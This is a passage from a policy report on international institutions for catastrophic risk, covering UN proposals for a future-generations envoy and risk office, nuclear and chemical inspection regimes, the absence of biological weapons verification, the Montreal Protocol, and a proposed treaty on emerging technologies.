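The disaster risk office has since done some of this work without a dedicated team. In 2023 it published a study by Maxime Stauffer and colleagues, who found the UN system poorly prepared for global catastrophic risk. In 2025 it was one of the two bodies behind Sundaram and Mani's review. Nobody at the office has the coordinating role that the Global Priorities Project had in mind.

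### Could a weak office make things worse?

The Global Priorities Project warned that its last two options could backfire. If the new body has little political weight, other officials can ignore its advice. If it has little money, or its staff lack security clearance, it cannot follow what governments are doing. Other departments may also decide that they no longer need to think about the long term because the new body does so. Future generations could then get less attention than they did before anyone represented them.

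Several countries have tried some form of representation, such as Wales's commissioner and Finland's parliamentary committee. The Global Priorities Project found little evidence of how well these institutions work, so their experience does little to show whether the warning is right. It also doubted that anyone could collect such evidence systematically, because few countries have these institutions and those countries are unusual in many other ways.

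Supporters have since made stronger claims without better evidence. Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'*, wrote that national envoys in places such as Wales and New Zealand had shown "real success", but cited the Welsh commissioner's own website as support. In 2025 the School of International Futures (SOIF), a British non-profit, published an open letter, *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, which cites the growing number of such representatives as "real proof" of their value. The first signatories included the current Welsh commissioner and a predecessor, who know the work well but were judging their own posts. Neither Day nor SOIF compares policy before and after a country appointed a commissioner, so the national record does not settle whether the warning is right.

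At the UN, the warning applies mainly to matters an agency already handles. For example, the disaster risk office might stop commissioning studies of extreme risk if a new office took over the subject. But a weak office could hardly reduce attention to matters no agency covers, such as the aftermath common to several hazards.

### The Office of Strategic Threats

The next proposal followed a 24-hour online conversation on 1 March 2021 among about a thousand professional futurists from 65 countries, organised by several futurist associations. One of these associations, the Millennium Project, then published a short memo, *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021). In June it published an open letter to Secretary-General Guterres in *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021). The 200 signatories included academics, diplomats and scientists.

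The memo lists ten threats to human survival:

- a weapon of mass destruction that one person builds and uses, probably with synthetic biology
- loss of control over future AI
- nuclear escalation and proliferation
- uncontrollable pandemics
- catastrophic global warming
- an asteroid collision
- a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field
- gamma-ray bursts
- malicious nanotechnology
- an accident in a particle accelerator

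The Millennium Project left out water shortages, the concentration of wealth and ethnic violence because it did not think they could cause extinction. But it did not rank its ten threats or say how likely any of them was. Physicists regard one of them, a particle accelerator accident, as practically impossible, since cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. An office that gave all ten equal attention would waste much of its time.

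The proposal was also unclear about how much the office would do. In the letter, the signatories wanted it to monitor threats and coordinate research on them. In the memo, the Millennium Project also wanted it to coordinate prevention, a far bigger job that would involve it in the work of every agency from the World Health Organization to the nuclear inspectorate.

The signatories asked Guterres only to support a General Assembly resolution that September directing UN staff to study whether such an office was feasible. A member state had to propose the resolution, so the Millennium Project appealed to governments to do so.

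The letter reached Guterres on 2 September 2021. Di Berardo (2022), in *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General*, published a message to the signatories from Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project's chair. Guterres had responded by asking Glenn to meet Ayaka Suzuki, the director of strategic planning in the Secretary-General's office, and the staff working on long-term risk. Glenn's group then drafted a survey of experts on how the UN should carry out its new plans for foresight (the organised study of possible futures).

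Glenn also told the signatories that the thrust of their proposal was now in *Our Common Agenda*, the report Guterres had published on 10 September. This was a generous assessment. Guterres did not propose an office, and his report came out eight days after the letter arrived, so the letter can have had little influence on it. Glenn did not mention a resolution or feasibility study in his message, and no government appears to have sponsored either. By then he was asking the signatories to lobby their foreign ministers to endorse Guterres's report instead.

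### Our Common Agenda

Governments had asked Guterres for recommendations in 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary. In *Our Common Agenda*, he wrote that the UN should define extreme and existential risks better but could not "wait for an agreement on definitions before we act". The report contains six proposals that relate to these risks.

A Special Envoy for Future Generations would represent people expected to be born over the coming century. A Futures Lab would assess the long-term effects of policies and report regularly on catastrophic risks. The UN would publish a separate report on global risks every five years. An Emergency Platform would bring together governments, UN agencies and others during a very large crisis, whatever its cause, and would not exist between crises. Governments would adopt a declaration on their duties to future generations. They might find a new use for the Trusteeship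 Council, a main organ of the UN that has been idle since 1994, when Palau, the last territory under its supervision, became independent. The Council could advise governments on behalf of future generations and help to manage global risks.

Guterres consulted outside experts including Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a well-known book on existential risk. Ord stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people. The distinction matters for an envoy because young people can already speak for themselves and mostly want different things from the UN, such as education and jobs.

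### Ord's sketch of 2022

Ord described a much more powerful institution in a short contribution to the UN Development Programme's 2022 report on human development. Ord argues that humanity must reduce the dangers it already faces and create lasting institutions to keep the risk low. Ord compares the first task to putting out fires and the second to setting up fire brigades and safety codes, and calls the result of doing both "existential security".

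The second task matters because even a moderate risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it continues indefinitely. Day notes that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have a 58% chance of surviving three centuries and almost no chance of surviving 3,000 centuries, which is roughly how long our species has existed. To have an even chance of lasting that long again, humanity would have to cut the risk to about one in 4,300 per century. Cremer and Kemp, among others, reject Ord's estimate, but even a risk ten times lower than his would be far above that level.

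According to Ord, the institution would need skill at forecasting, wide public trust, and great skill in coordination. Coordination would be hard because every country benefits from avoiding a catastrophe but the burden falls unevenly. Most of all, the institution would need strong and lasting support, since governments would have to give up some sovereignty. Ord compares the work to writing a constitution for humanity that binds later generations but lets them amend it.

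Ord acknowledged that governments did not support this enough in 2022, but thought that could change over years or decades, or quickly after a disaster, as it did when they founded the UN after the Second World War. A quick change is plausible after a disaster that leaves most governments intact, but Covid-19 had killed millions of people by 2022 without producing one. The website's editors objected that trust has to grow from communities upwards and that political elites cannot supply it, but they did not explain how community groups would restrain a nuclear-armed state.

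The sketch describes what an institution would need but not who would run it, what it could order others to do, or how it would begin. It is most useful for showing how small the other proposals are. An envoy with a few assistants might help build the support Ord wants, but could not do the institution's job.

### What survived into the Pact for the Future

Guterres wanted governments to decide on the proposals at a summit in 2023, but they did not meet until September 2024. In February 2024, Day warned that even the Emergency Platform was contentious, though quite feasible. At the summit, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact as annexes. The table shows what became of the six proposals.

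| Proposal in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | States "took note" of the idea; the UN has put the appointment on hold |
| Futures Lab | Exists as a network that trains UN staff in foresight |
| Regular report on global risks | Two editions so far |
| Emergency Platform | Not created; the Pact asks the Secretary-General to consider ways to respond to "complex global shocks" |
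| Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted in September 2024 |
| New role for the Trusteeship Council | None; the Council is still idle |

The proposals that survived best require governments only to read or sign something, and those that fared worst would have given someone a role in a crisis or a permanent role speaking for future people.

Even so, governments contested every sentence of the Declaration for months, according to Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, calls it the first intergovernmental agreement to protect the interests of people not yet born, but UNESCO's 1997 declaration on responsibilities towards future generations already included the warning that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". The UNESCO declaration had no visible effect,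 but the General Assembly will at least review what governments have done about the new one at a high-level meeting in 2028.

Governments also state in the Pact's opening paragraphs that catastrophic and existential risks are rising. This is close to the declaration that the Global Priorities Project suggested in 2017. The Project predicted that such a text would change little by itself, and the history of the envoy shows that this has been correct so far.

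### Two years without an envoy

According to Tilbury, Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, told a conference in Hamburg in October 2024 that Guterres would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". Guterres did not do so. UN staff had asked for about $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact and its annexes in 2025, including $3.3 million for the Global Digital Compact, according to UN budget documents. In December the General Assembly approved only $2.9 million and seven new posts, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN negotiations.

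Secretary-General Guterres tried again in May 2025, asking member states in the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) to pay for an Office of the Special Envoy from the regular budget. In June a budget committee of member states refused to fund the post. That same month, Sethi's *No second to spare* (2025) still described the envoy as "soon to be appointed".

By July, UN staff had finished the envoy's terms of reference and a budget proposal. According to the UN's web page tracking this commitment, *Paragraph 32(a)*, the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and reforms, until member states decide otherwise. Tilbury found the same in August 2026, and there has been no sign of an appointment since. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision will almost certainly fall to the next Secretary-General.

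Cost was probably not the main obstacle to an envoy for future generations. The General Assembly had asked for an envoy to combat Islamophobia in a resolution, and the UN gave that job to an official who already led another UN body. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Urge Swift Funding Approval to Launch Special Envoy Mandate* gives the request for 2025 as $871,200, which covered one very senior post and three others. An envoy for future generations on the same scale would take about one four-thousandth of the UN's regular budget. But the Assembly only took note of that proposal, which in UN language does not mean approving it, so any government that disliked the idea could refuse to pay without breaking a promise.

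Donors could still have funded the envoy, as the signatories of SOIF's letter expected, and a Secretary-General can appoint one on that basis. Guterres instead chose to wait for member states. An envoy whom member states had just declined to fund would have started with little authority.

Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have formed a group of supportive governments. Guterres's office was to set up a network of staff across UN agencies who would each be responsible for future generations, with a first meeting planned for early 2026. If it works, the network would partly address the concern that, with a single office, everyone else would forget the subject, because each agency would have someone to raise it.

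### Would the envoy work on catastrophic risk?

SOIF lists three tasks from the terms of reference. The envoy would help governments apply the Declaration, connect it with negotiations on other global issues, and get UN agencies to act on it. None of these tasks specifically concerns extinction or catastrophe. A policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government describes the job similarly and pairs the envoy with a UN forum where countries would learn from one another how to protect future generations.

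Sethi, a specialist in nuclear policy, argued that the envoy's mandate should also include raising awareness of nuclear, biological, climate and technological dangers. Sethi suggested that the envoy might convene summits on existential risk, where leaders could take part in crisis simulations, as they did at earlier summits on nuclear security. The terms of reference would probably allow this, since the second task is so broad, but they do not require it.

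The European Union's example hints that a UN envoy's work might focus on issues other than existential risk. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations, presented as its contribution to the Pact. Tilbury praises the Commission for quickly naming a responsible commissioner and setting a date for a progress report. The main policies Tilbury describes concern education, jobs, housing, health care, inheritance taxes and regions in decline. These are reasonable priorities, but they mostly affect people who are already alive. The Global Priorities Project warned in 2017 that a representative of future generations might spend little time on existential risk and more on less neglected subjects such as pollution and cultural heritage.

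The offices proposed in 2017 and 2021 would by definition have worked on extinction. The proposal for an envoy for future generations made much more progress with governments, perhaps because "future generations" is broad enough to cover almost any policy a government already favors.

### The argument from UN80

In March 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a programme of cuts and reforms named after the organisation's 80th anniversary. That September, in the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), he proposed spending about 15% less than in 2025 and abolishing almost 19% of posts. The estimates still have a section on the envoy's office, but the United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, published a month later, says the proposed budget no longer included the envoy's post.

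Day also wrote that article, and argued that the cuts made an envoy more necessary. In Day's view, the reforms had begun with a savings target and no idea of what the UN should become. An envoy could start by asking what kind of organisation would best handle the largest risks over several generations. Governments also had to choose among thousands of tasks they had given the UN over the decades, and an envoy could help them judge which cuts would prove expensive later. Day's example is disaster response, where saving money today could add to losses that already run into trillions of dollars. The envoy could also speak for small countries and young people, who felt excluded from the reforms.

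The point about false savings is good, but it does not depend on having an envoy. The UN's existing staff could estimate the long-term cost of each cut, and governments could ignore the estimates no matter who presented them. Day concedes that an envoy could not make governments more ambitious or directly influence the budget process. This is a large concession because the budget was the main reason for UN80.

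The argument is also out of date. Day wanted the envoy in place while a working group of governments considered how to create and review the UN's tasks. The group finished by the end of March 2026, and the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject on 31 March. Three months earlier, the Assembly had approved a budget of $3.45 billion for 2026 (IISD). The next Secretary-General may have to make further cuts, but the main decisions under UN80 were made without an envoy.

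Day had been more doubtful in a 2024 paper, which grouped the envoy with a scientific panel and a central world body. Day worried that all three looked like "familiar recipes" that had nearly always failed, but still thought they could make a big difference. The later article calls the envoy a small price to pay but does not discuss those doubts.

SOIF's letter makes the case more cautiously. Its signatories accept that the UN should not add posts in a crisis without a compelling reason, but say this one qualifies because private donors would pay for it and governments will review the Declaration in 2028. They are probably right that progress before the review will be slower without someone whose main job is to press for it. The post's value for reducing catastrophic risk would depend on whom the Secretary-General chose and what that person decided to work on.

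### An office and an envoy compared

An envoy and an office have different strengths. The comparison below distinguishes a team inside an existing agency, as the Global Priorities Project first suggested, from a standalone office.

| | Envoy | Team inside an agency | Separate office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A handful | A handful, plus help from the agency's specialists | Potentially dozens, if the General Assembly pays |
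| Access | Direct to the Secretary-General and often to ministers | Through the head of the agency | Depends on the rank of its director |
| Tenure | Until the Secretary-General or the donors lose interest | As long as the agency gives it priority | Usually long, subject to the budget |
| Power to compel | None | None | None |

An envoy is better at persuasion, because the envoy speaks in the Secretary-General's name and can ask to see a foreign minister, which the leader of a small team in the disaster risk office could rarely do. But an envoy with three assistants cannot monitor ten kinds of threat, keep up with the research on each and alert the UN at short notice. That work needs permanent specialists who can build up knowledge over many years.

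None of the three could inspect a laboratory, require a company to hand over test results or obtain a state's nuclear war plans. Their most important formal route to action would be the Secretary-General, who can bring to the Security Council any matter that may threaten international peace. An office that gave the Secretary-General an early and credible warning could therefore have some influence, although any permanent member could still veto the Council's response.

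An envoy can also lead to an office. The UN had an Envoy on Youth from 2013, and in 2022 the General Assembly created a permanent Youth Office to take over the work. The UN's technology envoy similarly led to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has existed since the start of 2025. In both cases, governments could see the envoy's work for several years before deciding whether to make it permanent.

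Governments have refused to fund even this first step on behalf of future generations. A small team in the disaster risk office would be easier to start, because it would need no new institution and could begin with the studies the office has already published. It would also have a clearer purpose than the envoy, since it would work only on extreme risk. The team would still be vulnerable in the next round of budget cuts, and it would have to compete for attention with work on the floods and earthquakes that happen every year.

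## Agencies with powers of inspection and enforcement

A few international agencies can enter a factory and measure what is inside, which no UN envoy could do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. Governments have phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer by using binding limits and trade restrictions, without inspectors. In 1946, the United States proposed a much more ambitious plan that would have put the most dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership.

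### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal prepared a plan with help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and material for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would be left with most of them if the system collapsed.

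Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a revised version that June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the authority own or manage all dangerous activities and license and inspect the rest. The authority alone would do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the world in nuclear knowledge to detect misuse.

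International ownership would have made inspection much simpler. An enrichment plant raises the concentration of uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for most reactor fuel and some bombs. If a government may lawfully own such a plant, inspectors have to work out how the government uses the enriched uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that under Baruch's plan, a government would have been in clear violation simply by owning one.

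Baruch also wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed. He estimated that a state could build a bomb within a year of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left little time for debate. His insistence on punishment was a major change from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which according to Los Alamos National Laboratory relied on openness and cooperation.

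The two governments also disagreed about who should act first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed secret information while the Americans kept their weapons. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have quit halfway having given up very little.

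Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

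A fairer schedule might have narrowed the gap, but it probably would not have produced a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that mistrust and conflicting interests could have caused the talks to fail for several independent reasons. By mid-1946, the American government had given up hope of agreement, and both it and the Soviet government were negotiating for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

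The veto got more attention than it deserved. Zaidi and Dafoe think removing it would probably have had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war. Removing the veto would not have made that war easier to fight.

### How nuclear inspection works

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 with a much weaker mandate. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for weapons. Most of its inspections now follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Every member of the treaty except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China gives up nuclear weapons and accepts checks on all its nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

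A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The inspectors then check the records in much the same way as an auditor checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 517 kg, the missing 3 kg might be stuck in the pipes, might be a measurement error, or might have been stolen. The agency uses 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb.

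The method works less well at very large plants. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-proof seals, and test dust for traces of undeclared work.

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared plant by accounting for declared nuclear material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places at short notice. Acceptance is voluntary. Most states have accepted the protocol, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

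The agency cannot punish states itself. If its board of 35 governments finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

### What inspectors could not do in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in a deal with six powers in 2015. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% typical of weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so inspectors could measure Iran's growing stock but had no power to stop Iran from adding to it.

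On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. The inspectors have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

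Iran has also not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The agency puts the stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. After further enrichment, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs, which matches an estimate by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they had not been able to verify it for 17 months. In September 2026 they did inspect the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

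Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about its programme. Iran's envoy argued that blaming Iran for the interruption of inspections reverses cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

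Iran's nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The attacks do not cancel Iran's duty to admit inspectors, but its fear that inspections could help an attacker is not absurd, since a precise record of where a country keeps its uranium would be useful to someone who wanted to bomb it. States are more likely to cooperate with inspectors if they believe inspection makes them safer, and Iran now has reason to doubt that.

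The case is also a rare test of Baruch's idea of punishment without a veto. Under the 2015 deal, the old UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Removing the veto made it possible to impose the penalty, but Russia and China do not recognise the sanctions, and Iran has still not opened the bombed sites.

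### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans an entire class of weapons for every member, including the great powers. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watched. They finished destroying the declared stocks in July 2023, which OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) calls "a great success". Inspectors also visit commercial plants that make or use chemicals suitable for weapons.

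Any OPCW member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on the other's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This is one of the strongest powers given to an international body, but no member has ever used it. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, finding nothing, or receiving a similar demand in return.

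In Syria, the inspectors could verify only what the government had declared. The country joined the convention in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, notes that President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless continued to use chemical weapons. Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 as a penalty. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government opened more sites and exposed what the inspectors had been unable to find. In July 2026 the executive council restored Syria's vote and approved plans to destroy part of a newly declared stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*.

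The OPCW is also short of money. In November 2026 it lacked a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. The work at risk includes destroying the munitions in Syria. A member can therefore weaken an inspectorate by not paying its full share, without leaving the treaty or voting against anything.

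The biological weapons treaty has no agency comparable to the OPCW. Its support unit has grown from three people to four since Rhodes and Kemp compared the biological and chemical weapons treaties in 2019. The table's figures for the OPCW's budget and industry inspections come from the OPCW (2025) budget decision, and the other figures are approximate.

| | IAEA | OPCW | Biological weapons treaty |
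|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,500 | About 500 | 4 |
| Yearly budget | More than €400 million, over a third of it for verification | €82.9 million in 2026, including €33.2 million for verification | Roughly $2 million, including meetings |
| Routine inspections | Declared nuclear material and plants | Declared weapons sites, plus 210 industry inspections approved for 2026 | None |
| Access to undeclared sites | Mainly in states that accept the Additional Protocol | Challenge inspections, never used | None |

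The 210 industry inspections are down from 241 per year before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to India (2025), which urged the OPCW to return to 241 in 2027, as the budget provides.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

Governments agreed on chemical inspections under unusually good conditions. The Cold War was ending, and the United States and the Soviet Union both had large, ageing stocks that were dangerous to store. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had made the danger obvious. Chemical companies helped design the inspections because they wanted to protect their reputation and trade secrets. Erath (2026) notes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons are also generally thought to have little military use, so the great powers were not giving up much.

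Chemical weapons are also easier to check for. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent and particular ingredients to make it. The negotiators could therefore list the relevant chemicals and set the quantities above which a plant had to be declared. Members also restrict trade in the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside the convention, which gives chemical companies a reason to want their government to join.

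Biological weapons are hard to detect by inspection, because they can be grown from a single vial of a pathogen in equipment that may also make vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence within hours. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspectors, so the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972, was able to secretly build the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people.

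Members began negotiating a verification system in 1995. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats but could expose its defensive research and its drug companies' secrets. American drug companies had been much less willing than the chemical industry to accept inspectors, since a sample of a valuable microbe could reveal years of research.

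Inspections in Iraq in the 1990s showed that biological inspections can work, however. UN inspectors found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and they could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In 1995, under pressure from this and other evidence, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors had sweeping powers that the Security Council had imposed after Iraq lost a war, and no state has volunteered for anything similar. A small group growing a pathogen in one room would also leave no such record of imports.

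As a result, the agencies' powers are poorly matched to the dangers. A chemical attack could kill thousands of people, but it is very hard to see how one could kill a tenth of humanity, as an engineered pathogen might.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments have had more success with the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 that required almost nothing specific. In 1987, after British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. They soon decided to end production altogether, and every UN member has joined the protocol. The world has phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting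 chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, an American firm, made about a quarter. DuPont resisted controls at first but began to support international limits in 1986. It expected regulation at home and was well placed to sell the substitutes, which were affordable for most uses. A US government study also found that the country would gain far more than it spent, even if it acted alone, because it would avoid so many skin cancers. This removed much of the temptation to free ride, which means to benefit while others pay.

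Members also agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and export markets, and the loss grew as more countries joined. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply. China and India held out for financial help, and joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund that pays the additional cost of switching. The fund has since spent more than four billion dollars.

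The protocol also has an unusual rule that lets a two-thirds majority bind every member to tighter limits on chemicals it already covers if governments cannot reach consensus. The majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. Governments have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because they know a vote is possible. This power is much more modest than the one Baruch wanted, but governments accepted it.

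There are no international inspectors because governments report their own figures, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped sharply. The air samples could not identify a particular factory, but they gave other governments evidence that China could not easily dismiss.

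### Which catastrophic risks meet the conditions

States have accepted inspection or binding limits when someone could check compliance without exposing too many other secrets, and when the most powerful countries had little to lose. The agreements on chemical weapons and CFCs met both conditions fairly well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty met the second only by letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons. It also promised the others help with nuclear power, just as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries comply with limits on CFCs.

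Few catastrophic risks meet both conditions. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Hazard | Can others check compliance? | What would powerful states lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes for missiles and large plants, less easily for stored warheads | Weapons they consider essential |
| Biological weapons | Only partly | Secrecy for defence research and drug companies |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes, at any scale that would cool the planet | Very little at present |
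| Climate change | Mostly, from fuel records and satellites | Cheap energy and income from fossil fuels |
| Natural pandemics | Partly, if inspectors could visit an outbreak early | Trade and travel after an outbreak is reported |
| Asteroids and super-volcanoes | Nobody to inspect | Little, apart from the cost of preparation |

Nuclear arms control shows that governments may not agree to limits even when they know how to verify them. American and Russian inspectors counted each other's missiles and warheads for years under New START, but the two governments have agreed to no such limits since it expired.

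Solar geoengineering is the risk best suited to an agency that can inspect and enforce. To cool the climate, a country would have to spray particles into the upper atmosphere for years, which aircraft and satellites could detect. No government does this on a large scale, so none would have to close an industry or give up a weapon to accept limits. But in 2019 and 2024, governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree to have experts assess the subject. Some feared that a study would make the technology seem acceptable, while others did not want to restrict research. Limits would probably be easier to agree on now than after someone has started, since a country suffering from extreme heat might later want to use the technology.

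The Montreal Protocol's approach does not fit climate change as a whole, because billions of people burn fossil fuels and many governments depend on the income, but it does fit parts of the problem. In 2016 governments extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. These gases do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Relatively few companies make them and substitutes exist, so governments could use the same trade rules and fund, but they have found no equivalent for coal.

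## Treaties against catastrophes from new technologies

Governments give up less when they limit a technology before anyone has built an industry or an arsenal around it. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, proposed a treaty to do this for several technologies at once. (He is not the Wilson who counted UN documents with Boyd.) The treaty would begin with bioengineering, AI and nanotechnology, which means building materials and machines on the scale of billionths of a metre. Wilson uses Bostrom and Ćirković's low threshold for a global catastrophe, ten million deaths.

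### The gaps Wilson found in existing law

Wilson thought only bioengineering already posed a catastrophic risk. His main example was a 2011 experiment in which scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread easily among ferrets. Such a virus might escape, or someone might copy the method. Wilson found almost no international law on nanotechnology or AI, so he focused on the agreements that might apply to bioengineering.

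| Agreement | What members must do | Why Wilson thought it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Control the risks of living modified organisms | It sets no laboratory standards and has no means of enforcement |
| Cartagena Protocol | Assess the risks of modified organisms, mainly those that cross borders | Most laboratory work stays in one country, and each government decides which risks are acceptable |
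| Biological Weapons Convention | Keep no biological agents without a peaceful purpose | It permits dangerous research for peaceful purposes, and nobody inspects |
| Council of Europe's biomedicine convention | Ban genetic changes that people would pass on to their children | It binds only some European states |

The United States has joined neither of the first two treaties. If a virus escapes from a laboratory, the Cartagena Protocol requires the government there to warn the countries the virus might reach, but a warning would come too late to prevent a pandemic. The protocol also lets each government choose its own level of risk, which is reasonable for modified maize but not for a virus that could spread from a single laboratory to every country.

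The weapons treaty has a different weakness. It prohibits agents according to their purpose, so it does not cover a well-meant experiment that goes wrong. Much of this research is "dual use", meaning that it can serve peaceful or hostile ends. Many scientists defended the bird flu experiment, for example, as a way to prepare a remedy in case the virus mutated naturally. In 2006 and 2011 the treaty's members called on one another to make laboratories safer, but the calls were not binding.

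Wilson's concern about inherited genetic changes is less convincing, since it is hard to see how they could kill a tenth of humanity. But he was right that no global treaty prohibited them. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court jailed him under Chinese law.

### Who would decide that a technology is dangerous
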